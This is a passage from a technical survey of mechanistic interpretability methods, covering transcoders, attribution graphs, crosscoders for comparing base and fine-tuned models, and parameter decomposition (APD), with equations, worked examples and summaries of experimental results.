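This is called a skip transcoder. The matrix models whatever part of the layer is linear, and the latents model the rest. The table compares skip transcoders with SAEs trained on MLP outputs, both with 32 active latents. The interpretability score is the percentage of cases in which a language model, given an explanation of a latent, correctly judges whether highlighted words activated it.

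| Model | Interpretability, SAE | Interpretability, skip transcoder | Rise in prediction loss, SAE | Rise in prediction loss, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 74.6 | 86.4 | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 410M | 78.4 | 89.5 | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2 | 85.7 | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5 | 84.6 | 1.60% | 0.53% |

On Pythia 160M, a plain transcoder scored 85.4 for interpretability, nearly as high as the skip version, but raised the prediction loss by 1.23%, more than the SAE did. So changing the target seems to explain most of the gain in interpretability, and the skip version's extra matrix explains the gain in accuracy.

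Neither measure captures a drawback of the extra matrix. The matrix is active on every input and connects every input entry to every output entry, so the sparse parts no longer account for all of the layer's computation. Paulo and colleagues leave interpreting this matrix to later work. They also found about as much feature absorption in transcoders as in SAEs, although the results were noisy.

### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

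With one transcoder per layer, a feature that several layers reinforce needs a separate latent in each. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, simplify this with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer l is

ŷ(l) = Σ zᵢdᵢ(l)

The sum covers all latents that read from layer l or earlier, and dᵢ(l) is the direction latent i writes to layer l. The loss adds up the squared errors of all the layers, plus a penalty for each latent of

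λ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖zᵢ)

Here c is a constant and ‖dᵢ‖ is the combined length of all the directions the latent writes. Tanh rises from zero and levels off at one, so a very strong latent adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately strong one. The penalty is therefore closer to a count of active latents than the L1 penalty is.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with the largest transcoder's predictions, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts, a higher share than with a separate transcoder for each layer. The test excluded the easiest cases, because they used only prompts that the original model had completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Replacing every MLP is harder than replacing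 one, because errors build up and later transcoders receive inputs unlike those they were trained on.

Transcoders only approximate the MLPs they replace, so to study a single prompt, researchers add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction, as a constant for each layer and token. They also hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their original values. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

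They use it to draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are active latents, input tokens, error terms and possible output tokens. The weight of an edge between two latents is the earlier latent's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the later one. The edges into a latent add up to its value before the threshold that decides whether it activates. A graph can have millions of edges, so they remove the nodes with the least influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, with a 20% reduction in the share of behavior explained.

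In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents for writing each word's first letter, and from there to latents for "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which are held fixed, so the graph can't show this effect.

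An exact match with the original output is not evidence that a graph is right. Even a transcoder that always predicted zero would give an exact match, because the error terms would then contain everything the MLPs produced. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't explain what they contribute. A better test is to change a latent's strength and check whether other latents and the output change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues report that the changes generally matched the predictions, at least qualitatively, with some deviations.

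They also looked at the connection strengths without reference to a prompt. These were often harder to interpret than the graphs because overlapping directions interfere with each other. The connections hold for every input, but many may not matter on any input the model receives.

### A substitute that memorizes

A transcoder can predict a layer's output accurately but compute it differently from the layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting, where many algorithms put the same list in the same order. SAE latents that accurately describe an activation vector are at least a valid description of what it contains, but a transcoder is also meant to show how the layer works, which accurate predictions don't guarantee.

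Olah's example uses a layer that replaces each entry of a vector with its absolute value. The transcoder normally learned the right solution, with one latent for positive values of each entry and one for negative values. He then repeated a single input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the training data. At a repetition rate of 5%, the transcoder learned an extra latent that detected p and wrote p to the output. The latents for the first three entries shifted so that they no longer activated on p.

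The original layer treats p like any other input, so the extra latent describes something that only the transcoder does. The sparsity penalty favors this latent because the memorized solution needs only one active latent on p, while the correct solution needs three. Olah found that this memorization, which resembles feature absorption, appeared when the product of the repetition rate and the penalty strength was high enough.

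His proposed remedy compares Jacobians. The Jacobian of a layer is a table showing how much each output entry changes when each input entry changes slightly. Suppose the memorizing latent has strength ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes (1, 1, 1). On p its output is exactly right, but the Jacobians for the first three entries differ:

| | Original layer | Memorizing latent |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of x₁ on the three outputs | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
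| Effect of x₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Effect of x₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah adds the squared difference between the two tables to the loss. In this example the squared difference is 6, although the squared error in the output is zero. Calculating the full tables for a real model would take a lot of computation, but multiplying both by the same random vectors and comparing the results gives the correct squared difference on average. In the toy model, adding this term removed the memorizing latent, though the latents for the first three entries remained slightly inaccurate.

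Olah calls these results very preliminary and points out two problems. A transcoder might achieve a spurious match by adding barely active latents with large weights, which would change its Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the model's Jacobian will contain traces of those other features, which the transcoder shouldn't have to copy.

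### Shortcuts across layers

Olah notes that an ordinary transcoder can diverge from the model only within a single layer, because it has to predict each layer's real output from that layer's real input. Cross-layer transcoders are less constrained. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) studies a small logical network whose workings are known and finds that cross-layer transcoders can replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations.

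It's easy to see why sparsity might encourage this. Suppose layer 1 computes "A and B", and layer 2 combines that result with C to compute "A and B and C". A faithful transcoder has a latent for each step, and both are active when all three conditions hold. A cross-layer transcoder can instead have two latents that both read from layer 1:

- ReLU(A + B + C − 2), which is active when all three hold and writes the correct output to both layers
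- ReLU(A + B − C − 1), which is active when A and B hold without C and writes only to layer 1

The second version reproduces both layers exactly with the same number of latents, but never has more than one active. In its graph, layer 2 would appear not to use layer 1's result. A separate transcoder for layer 2 couldn't bypass that result, because its latents would have to read layer 2's input.

Researchers don't yet know how often cross-layer transcoders do this in real language models. In the forum discussion of the paper by Lange and colleagues (2026), a co-author mentioned an unexplained finding that cross-layer transcoders fail on memorized text, which should have been the easiest case.

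### Latents that match single neurons

Transcoders were meant to replace neurons, because many neurons respond to unrelated things. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many of the most-used latents in transcoders are close copies of neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski studied 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. These language models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two measurements of the input. A strongly active neuron responds mainly to the sum of its two measurement directions if its value is positive, and to their difference if its value is negative, so they count each neuron as two possible parts. They say a latent matches a neuron if its read and write directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of that same neuron.

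The table shows the results for four Gemma 3 models, two-thirds of the way through each network.

| Model | Latents that match a neuron | Share of all latent activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Matching latents are a minority of the dictionary but are active far more often than the rest. They are much less common in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, their share of activations starts near zero and passes 50% around the middle of the network.

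The matching latents also appear to account for much of Llama 3.1 8B's ability to add. Earlier researchers had traced addition in this model to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found latents that matched these neurons, and removing the latents' contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Another comparison counted the latents that reappear when a transcoder is trained from a different random seed. With about 32,000 latents, 9,800 had a close match in the other transcoder, and 7,600 of those also matched a neuron. With a million latents, only 22,000 reappeared, and 10,500 of those matched a neuron. A dictionary about thirty times larger therefore had only slightly more than twice as many stable latents.

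They also found that in a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The latents that matched neurons had the same similarity on their own, while the rest had a similarity of about 0.05. This test may favor neurons, because an MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each neuron.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then kept only the most active neurons for each token and trained a linear correction to their combined output. With the corrected neurons, the model's predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original model's than with transcoders, although the neurons reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. But they trained the correction partly on KL divergence and don't describe giving the transcoders similar training. Karvonen's results for SAEs suggest that even brief fine-tuning on KL divergence can help a lot, so the comparison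 may exaggerate the neurons' advantage.

Neurons represented narrow concepts worse than transcoder latents did. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder latent and the neuron in Gemma 3 4B that best detected the pair, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. That text contained the pair in 75.6% of cases for latents and almost never for neurons. The neurons had still scored well as detectors, so a good detection score doesn't show that a latent or neuron represents the concept. This weakens the paper's finding that neurons matched or beat transcoders on 113 detection tasks.

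The remaining latents may also be unstable partly because training barely changed them. In one type of transcoder, latents that didn't match neurons stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. Starting the latents at neuron directions instead raised the share that read along a direction similar to a neuron's from 11% to 92%, using a similarity threshold of 0.5, and training reached the same loss sooner. Very different dictionaries can therefore predict a layer about equally well, so we can't tell from the loss alone which one describes the layer's parts.

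These results weaken the case for learned dictionaries in later layers, where a researcher could learn a good deal from the strongest neurons without training anything. But they don't show that neurons alone are enough. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that also responded to unrelated things, while transcoder latents that each combined two to four neurons responded more specifically to "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model really represents such concepts.

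### Penalizing connections between latents

A transcoder limits how many latents are active but not how many earlier latents each one depends on. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) penalize those dependencies directly. They train one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, keeping the original MLP between them. They determine how the latents are connected by decoding the input latents, running the result through the MLP, and encoding the MLP's output.

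Let Jᵢⱼ be how fast output latent i changes as input latent j changes. The loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ|Jᵢⱼ|

Here x and y are the MLP's input and output. Both SAEs use TopK, so exactly k latents are active on each side. The last term is an L1 penalty on connections. If λ is zero, the two train independently as ordinary SAEs.

The full table of connections would be far too large to use. With 32,000 latents on each side, it has about a billion entries for every token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. But only k input latents and k output latents are active, so only k² entries matter, and with k = 32 that is 1,024. For an MLP of the older kind used in GPT-2, the chain rule gives them directly:

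J = E W₂ G W₁ D

D holds the directions of the active input latents, and E holds the encoder rows of the active output latents. W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's two matrices, and G holds the slope of each neuron's nonlinear function. Multiplying by G only rescales entries, so the calculation needs just three matrix multiplications. Training a pair of these SAEs on Pythia 70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for a single ordinary SAE.

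The penalty worked on Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. At a suitable λ, it left far fewer large connections than ordinary SAEs have, with only slightly worse prediction loss and similar interpretability scores. Higher values of λ reduced quality, almost entirely in the output SAE.

Farnik and colleagues repeated the experiment on a network whose weights they had randomized. Its connections were less sparse than the trained network's, both with and without the penalty, and the penalty increased their sparsity by less. This is a useful control because earlier work had found that ordinary SAEs get similar interpretability scores on random and trained networks. The result suggests that the sparsity comes partly from training, not only from the penalty.

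A slope describes only small changes, so a connection near zero might still matter when a latent changes a lot. To check this, they lowered input latents by 1, a large change given a median strength of 2.5. In 97.7% of pairs, the output latent changed by almost exactly the amount the slope predicted. Many of these pairs probably had slopes near zero, where agreement is easy. The test also changed only one latent at a time, so it might miss cases where two input latents matter only in combination.

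The method keeps the original MLP in place, so it can't replace the MLP's computation with a different one, whereas a transcoder can. However, Farnik and colleagues have applied it only to single layers with the older, ungated kind of MLP, and most recent models use gated MLPs.

The penalty on connections also does not discourage latents that combine several features. Suppose an MLP passes color and shape through unchanged. Separate latents for "blue" and "square" on each side require two connections of strength 1, while a single "blue square" latent on each side requires only one. The penalty therefore favors the combined latent, as L0 does.

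## One feature across several layers or models: crosscoders

A feature often stays in the residual stream for many layers. If we train a separate SAE on each of ten successive layers, a feature present in all ten needs a latent in each SAE and so adds ten to the total number of active latents. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a network combines two features into a third and keeps all three for several layers. Separate SAEs describe this with 13 latents, and most of the connections between them only show a feature persisting from one layer to the next. Three latents would be enough if each could cover several layers.

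A crosscoder is a dictionary whose latents can each represent one feature across several layers or models. A crosscoder may also help if neighboring layers each compute part of a feature, since a dictionary trained on one of those layers would capture only part of it.

### One strength, many directions

A crosscoder reads the activation vectors x(1), x(2) and so on from all the layers it covers. It adds up what it measures in each and produces one code:

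z = ReLU(U(1)x(1) + U(2)x(2) + … + b)

It then rebuilds each layer's vector from that code, using a separate set of directions for each layer:

x̂(l) = c(l) + z₁d₁(l) + z₂d₂(l) + …

The loss adds up the squared errors of all the layers and a penalty for each latent:

loss = Σ‖x(l) − x̂(l)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ(‖dᵢ(1)‖ + ‖dᵢ(2)‖ + …)

Unlike in an SAE, the directions don't have to have length one, because the penalty already takes their lengths into account.

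Separate directions for each layer are useful. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that the strength of most latents peaked at one layer and declined, often gradually, on either side. The latents' directions drifted substantially from layer to layer, even where the latents remained strong. The earlier dictionaries by Yun and colleagues used the same directions at every layer, so they would have split a drifting feature into several.

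Unlike separate SAEs, a crosscoder assumes that a feature's strengths in different layers always rise and fall in the same proportion, because each latent has only one strength per input. A single latent can't represent a feature that is strong in early layers and weak in later ones on some inputs, and the reverse on others.

### What a shared latent costs

Suppose a feature is present in two layers, with strength 2 and a direction of length 1 in each. We can describe it with a separate latent for each layer or with one shared latent. Both descriptions are exact, so only the sparsity penalty differs.

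| Description | Active latents | Penalty with summed lengths | Penalty with joined length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per layer | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| One shared latent | 1 | 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 | 2 × √2 = 2.83 |

The last column treats a latent's directions in the two layers as one long vector and uses the length of that vector. The shared latent scores lower on this measure, and also on the number of active latents. But the crosscoder's actual penalty, in the middle column, is the same for both descriptions. It still counts a feature once for every layer it appears in, so a feature that persists through ten layers adds as much to the penalty as it would in ten SAEs. Sharing helps in training mainly because it uses one dictionary entry instead of several, which leaves room for other features.

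The two penalties also treat weak contributions differently. Suppose an active latent has strength 1 and should add a vector of length 1 to the first layer and 0.2 to the second. With λ = 0.5, the loss under the summed penalty is lowest when those lengths are 0.75 and 0, which removes the latent from the second layer. The joined penalty shrinks both in proportion, to about 0.75 and 0.15. Lindsey and colleagues used the summed penalty in all their experiments. They recommend the joined one when finding latents specific to one layer isn't necessary, because it gives a better tradeoff between error and the number of active latents.

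"Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing" compares a crosscoder covering all 18 layers of a model with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which suggests that the layers contain a lot of repeated structure. But at large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Its advantage was largest when each active crosscoder latent was counted once for the whole model, while the L0s of all the SAEs were added up. This is the right comparison for someone who wants the fewest latents to study, but it counts a crosscoder latent with 18 directions the same as an SAE latent with one.

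A newer comparison raises doubts about what those shared latents represent. *fmxcoders* (2026) had a language model sort crosscoder latents into "semantic" ones, which respond to different words with related meanings, and "surface" ones, which respond to things like punctuation or word fragments. Standard crosscoders trained on four language models each had between 128 and 405 semantic latents and thousands of surface latents. A redesigned crosscoder had between 1,200 and 3,300 semantic latents.

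Sharing latents doesn't prevent feature absorption either, and absorption across layers can be misleading in a new way. Take the earlier pair of features, with a general one on 30% of inputs and a specific one on 10%, always together with the first. Suppose the general feature is present in both layers, but the network computes the specific one only in the second. With one latent for each feature, L0 is 0.4 and the average summed penalty is

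0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.7

With absorption, the specific latent also writes the general feature's direction in both layers, and the general latent is silent whenever the specific one is active. L0 falls to 0.3 and the penalty to

0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × (1 + √2) = 0.64

The specific latent now writes a full-length direction in the first layer, so a researcher could easily conclude that the network had already computed the specific feature there.

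### Comparing two models

The same equations work if x(1) and x(2) come from two different models processing the same text. Researchers often compare a base model, trained only to predict text, with a fine-tuned version, trained further, for example, to answer questions as an assistant. They call this comparison model diffing.

If a latent's direction has almost no length in one model, they interpret it as a concept that only the other model has. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure this with a score based on the latent's two lengths:

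score = ½(1 + (chat length − base length) / the larger of the two)

A score of 1 means the latent writes only to the chat model, 0 means it writes only to the base model, and 0.5 means it writes equally to both. Latents that score at least 0.9 are called "chat-only".

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model using a crosscoder with a million latents. The latents fell into three clear groups, with four to five thousand specific to each model and most of the rest shared. Most of the model-specific latents, however, were hard to interpret.

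### How the penalty produces false differences

Minder and colleagues argue that a latent can score as chat-only even though its concept is present in both models. They identify two ways the penalty can cause this.

They call the first Complete Shrinkage. If a concept is weaker in the base model, the summed penalty can reduce its direction there to zero, as happened to the weaker layer in the example above. The base model's activation vectors still contain the concept, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

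The other is Latent Decoupling, in which the crosscoder reconstructs the same concept with different latents in the two models. Suppose a concept has a direction of length 1 in each model and strength 1 whenever it is present. It is present in both models on 8% of inputs, only in the chat model on 1%, and only in the base model on 1%. An accurate description has three latents, one for each case. The decoupled description has two, one active whenever the concept is present in the chat model and the other whenever it is present in the base model.

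| Description | L0 | Average penalty with summed lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, chat-only and base-only latents | 0.08 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.10 | 0.08 × 2 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.18 |
| Two latents, one for each model | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 |

Both descriptions are exact and have the same penalty, but the second uses fewer dictionary entries. Its "chat-only" latent is active mostly on inputs where the base model has the concept too. Here, L0 favors the accurate description, unlike in the absorption example.

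To detect these errors, they use a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a latent's direction in the chat model and finds the multiple of the latent's contribution that best fits the base model's activation vectors:

β(base) = the β that minimizes Σ‖β zᵢdᵢ(chat) − x(base)‖²

They calculate β(chat) in the same way and divide the first number by the second. The ratio should be near 0 for a concept that only the chat model has and near 1 for one that both models have equally. In the example above, the false chat-only latent is active on 9% of inputs, and the concept is present in the base model on 8%, so the ratio is 8/9, or 0.89.

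They also run the test separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model's activations and on its error. If the concept appears in the error, the cause is Complete Shrinkage. If it appears in the reconstruction, other latents encode it, which is Latent Decoupling.

### Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK

BatchTopK replaces a crosscoder's L1 penalty with a cap on the number of active latents across a batch. It keeps the latents for which activation times the summed length of the decoder vectors is largest. The training loss no longer pushes a weak decoder direction to zero, and using two latents where one would do takes up an extra place under the cap.

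Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. The table shows how many latents scored as specific to the fine-tuned model and how many of those were false, meaning their Latent Scaling ratio was above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: specific latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: specific latents | BatchTopK: false |
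|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The BatchTopK lists are shorter partly because the cutoff is strict. On the Gemma chat pair, 301 BatchTopK latents and 13 L1 latents had Latent Scaling ratios below 0.2.

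These results rely on Latent Scaling to decide which latents are false. A second experiment provides a check by using the model's output instead. The researchers added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activation vector, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. Adding all the latents reduced the divergence on the first nine tokens of a response by 78% with either crosscoder.

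They then split each crosscoder's 3,176 highest-scoring latents into two halves by score. With BatchTopK, the higher-scoring half reduced the divergence by 50% and the other half by only 6%. With L1, the higher-scoring half did no better than the other. But when they ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the higher-ranked half did nearly as well as the best BatchTopK half. So both crosscoders capture about the same amount of the difference between the models, but with L1 the lengths of a latent's directions are a poor guide to which latents matter.

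Many of the BatchTopK chat-only latents are easy to interpret. One activates on false statements by the user, and another on questions about the model's own feelings. But over full responses, at least as much of the difference between the models was in the crosscoders' reconstruction errors as in their reconstructions. Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder can't show whether fine-tuning created a concept or made the model use an existing one in new contexts.

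### The opposite bias

BatchTopK avoids many false differences between models but may miss real ones. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it selects a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, over a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one. Choosing the active latents separately for each model removed this preference for shared latents, but it produced more false chat-only latents and no more real ones.

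An ordinary L1 crosscoder has a related problem when its dictionary is too small. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. They attribute this to competition for dictionary entries. A shared latent has twice the penalty but reduces the error in both models, so a model-specific latent has to be active on more inputs to be worth including. They reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features and lowered the penalty on those latents to 10–20% of its usual level. The model-specific latents were then active less often and easier to interpret.

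Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, go further by reserving latents for each model and preventing them from writing to the other. In synthetic data with known concepts, this method recovered more of the model-specific concepts but also produced more false positives. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, it found a latent for American exceptionalism in Llama and several for pro-Chinese-government narratives in Qwen. A standard crosscoder found only one broad latent for those narratives.

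These reserved latents are model-specific by design, so the researchers needed separate evidence that the concepts were model-specific too. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each latent's direction, and compared the effects of adding the original and translated directions. The effects differed more often for reserved latents than for the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder.

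Small changes are especially easy to miss, because they add little to the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, studied models fine-tuned on narrow tasks, such as hiding a secret word or believing a false fact. They added a loss term for the difference between the two models' activation vectors, which only the latents not reserved for shared features can reduce:

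‖(x(tuned) − x(base)) − Σ zᵢ(dᵢ(tuned) − dᵢ(base))‖²

In all ten fine-tuned models they tested, this produced latents that changed the trained behavior when added or subtracted, and existing crosscoders did not find latents with comparable effects. However, a method that doesn't use a dictionary did about as well.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied crosscoders to pairs of activation vectors from Pythia 1.4B, including pairs from different layers and from different points in training. Crosscoders with a joint penalty or TopK learned no latents specific to one side of any pair. Finding no model-specific latents is therefore weak evidence that two models have the same features.

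### Following a model through training

Crosscoders can also compare saved copies of one model from different stages of its training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses them to track how features emerge and change. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares how much each latent is estimated to contribute to correct answers on a task at each stage, rather than relying only on the lengths of the latent's directions. This is closer to measuring whether the model uses a feature, but the result depends on the choice of task.

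*Learning to Read Out* (2026) adapts the method to decompose weights instead of activations, specifically the rows of the matrix that turns a model's final activation vector into a score for each token. It also uses a separate gate for each stage of training, so a latent can be active at one stage and inactive at another. This relaxes the assumption that a latent has the same strength everywhere, but according to the paper, the sparse decomposition still isn't unique.

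## Weights as a sum of parts, few of them used on each input

Nearly every method so far learns directions for the activation vectors that the network's weights produce. A transcoder comes closer to the weights because it learns to predict a layer's output from its input, but it is a substitute for the layer and can compute that output differently. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) splits the weights themselves. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), looks for parts that add up to the original weights, with only a few of them needed on any one input.

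### The case for looking in the weights

A network's weights, written in one long list, form a vector in parameter space, which has one dimension for each weight. Braun and colleagues propose that the network's mechanisms, the separate steps of its algorithm, are also vectors in this space, and that each implements part of what the network does.

One argument for decomposing weights is that whatever a network learns has to end up in them, because gradient descent changes nothing else. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) states that if training writes mechanisms directly into the weights, it is natural to look for them there. A vector in parameter space can also span several neurons, attention heads or layers, so researchers wouldn't need a different method for each kind of architecture.

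It's hard to dispute that the weights contain the mechanisms, but this doesn't show that each mechanism has its own vector. A compressed archive, for example, contains all its documents, but it isn't a sum of smaller archives, one for each document.

The argument also assumes that a network doesn't need all of its mechanisms at once. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. On an input that calls for this fact, changing the part of the weights that stores it would change the output. On any other input, we should be able to set that part to zero without changing the output.

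Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, give a reason to expect that a network uses few of its parts on each input. Large networks have many weight settings that perform equally well on the training data, so the weights can change in some directions without hurting performance. A small subset of the data probably allows even more such directions. But Chrisman and colleagues suspect that this freedom exists because today's networks have more weights than they need. A training method that packed mechanisms more tightly could make them interfere so much that none could be removed cleanly.

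Some mechanisms, such as one that tracks position in the text, may be in use on nearly every input. APD can represent such a mechanism as a part that is always active. But if there are two such mechanisms, a preference for few active parts gives no reason to keep them separate.

### Whether mechanisms add up

Adding the weights of two mechanisms doesn't generally add what they do. Suppose mechanism A multiplies its input by a matrix A₁ and then by A₂, and mechanism B does the same with B₁ and B₂. A network whose weights are the sum of the two computes

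(A₂ + B₂)(A₁ + B₁) = A₂A₁ + B₂B₁ + A₂B₁ + B₂A₁

We want only the first two terms. In the other two, each mechanism takes the other's intermediate result as input. These terms vanish if A₂ maps every output of B₁ to zero and B₂ maps every output of A₁ to zero. With more mechanisms than dimensions, some interference remains unless a nonlinear function such as ReLU removes it.

Braun and colleagues use the term "parameter linearity" for the assumption that a network's mechanisms sum to its weights. They support it by citing theoretical designs for packing many small circuits into one network, which add the circuits' weights together and keep the interference small. They say only experiments can settle whether real networks satisfy the assumption.

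Even if a network's mechanisms sum to its weights, a set of parts with the same sum may not be the right set. In the earlier example, a general feature is present on 30% of inputs and a specific one on 10%, always together with the first. Let G be the weights that process the general feature and S those that process the specific one. The parts G and S have an L0 of 0.4. The three parts G, G + S, and −G also sum to G + S, but their L0 is only 0.3, because G is enough when only the general feature is present and G + S is enough when both are. This is feature absorption again, with a third part, −G, that corrects the sum but is not used on any input.

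To exclude such cases, Braun and colleagues require the output to stay the same when we remove any combination of the unused parts, fully or partly. The three parts fail this test because, if only the general feature is present, removing −G while keeping the other two doubles the general feature's effect. The requirement also excludes a more extreme case they describe, in which the parts are unrelated expert networks, one for each task, plus a last part containing the original weights minus all of the experts.

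### How APD finds the parts

APD can't test every combination of removals, so it relies on an estimate. It starts with a chosen number of parameter components P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, each a full-sized vector in parameter space, and trains them with three losses. If θ is the vector of original weights, then

faithfulness loss = ‖θ − (P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …)‖²

For each input, APD then estimates how much each component matters. It calculates the gradient gₒ of each output o, which records how fast that output changes as each weight changes, and combines these into one number for each component:

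attribution of Pᵢ = √(average over outputs of (gₒ · Pᵢ)²)

The product gₒ · Pᵢ estimates how much the output would change if we removed the component, assuming that the output changes at a constant rate as the component is removed. This assumption can be wrong even in a tiny network. Suppose the output is a × b × x, with a = 2, b = 3 and x = 1, and one component contains both weights. Removing it lowers the output by 6, but the estimate is 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12, because the effect of removing each weight is calculated with the other still in place. The estimate can also be far too small. When an attention head puts nearly all its attention on one token, its gradients are close to zero, although removing its weights could change the output a lot.

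APD keeps the k components with the highest attributions, adds them together, and runs the network with only those weights:

minimality loss = D(f(x, θ), f(x, sum of selected components))

Here f(x, θ) is the network's output on input x, and D is a measure of distance such as squared error or KL divergence. Reducing this loss makes the selected components better at producing the output by themselves. In practice, APD applies the cap across a batch, as BatchTopK does for SAEs, so some inputs can have more active components than others.

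Components trained only to match the network's output can compute it differently from the network, as can also happen with end-to-end SAEs. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues therefore also trained the selected components to reproduce the network's internal activations. They didn't want an exact match everywhere, because unused mechanisms probably add a little noise to those activations before a nonlinear function filters it out. They have no principled way to choose which activations to match.

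The third loss keeps each component simple. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction, and the strengths of these pieces are its singular values. The matrix's rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. Like L0, rank changes in whole steps, so APD uses a smoother substitute:

simplicity loss = sum of (singular value)ᵖ over all matrices in the selected components

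The experiments set p to 0.9 or 1. APD adds the three losses, with coefficients that the researcher chooses. It treats all the network's biases (its learned offsets) as a single part that is always active.

### The bit count behind the losses

Braun and colleagues derive the minimality and simplicity losses from minimum description length. If there are C components, naming one takes log₂ C bits. They add α bits for each unit of rank, which gives

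bits per input = L0 × log₂ C + α × (total rank of the active components)

This formula can favor merging two rank-one components. Suppose there are 1,024 components, so naming one takes 10 bits, and α is 8. When both components are active, they take 36 bits separately but 26 if merged into one component of rank two. When only one is needed, the merged component still takes 26 bits, while the separate component takes 18. If the two are used equally often, merging saves bits when more than about 62% of the inputs that use one also use the other.

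The value of α therefore controls how finely APD divides the network. When α is zero, all the components merge into the original network. As α grows, every component eventually has rank one. If the number of components is also fixed, the total is then L0 times a constant, as in the simple bit count for SAEs.

The link to description length is loose in two respects. Braun and colleagues describe α as the number of bits needed to state an attribution. But a component is either included in the second run of the network or left out, so a receiver who had the components could reproduce the output without knowing the attributions. It makes more sense to think of α as setting how heavily the researcher penalizes rank. Training also doesn't minimize the number of active components. The researcher sets that number in advance, and APD minimizes the resulting error.

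### The same sparsity, applied to weights

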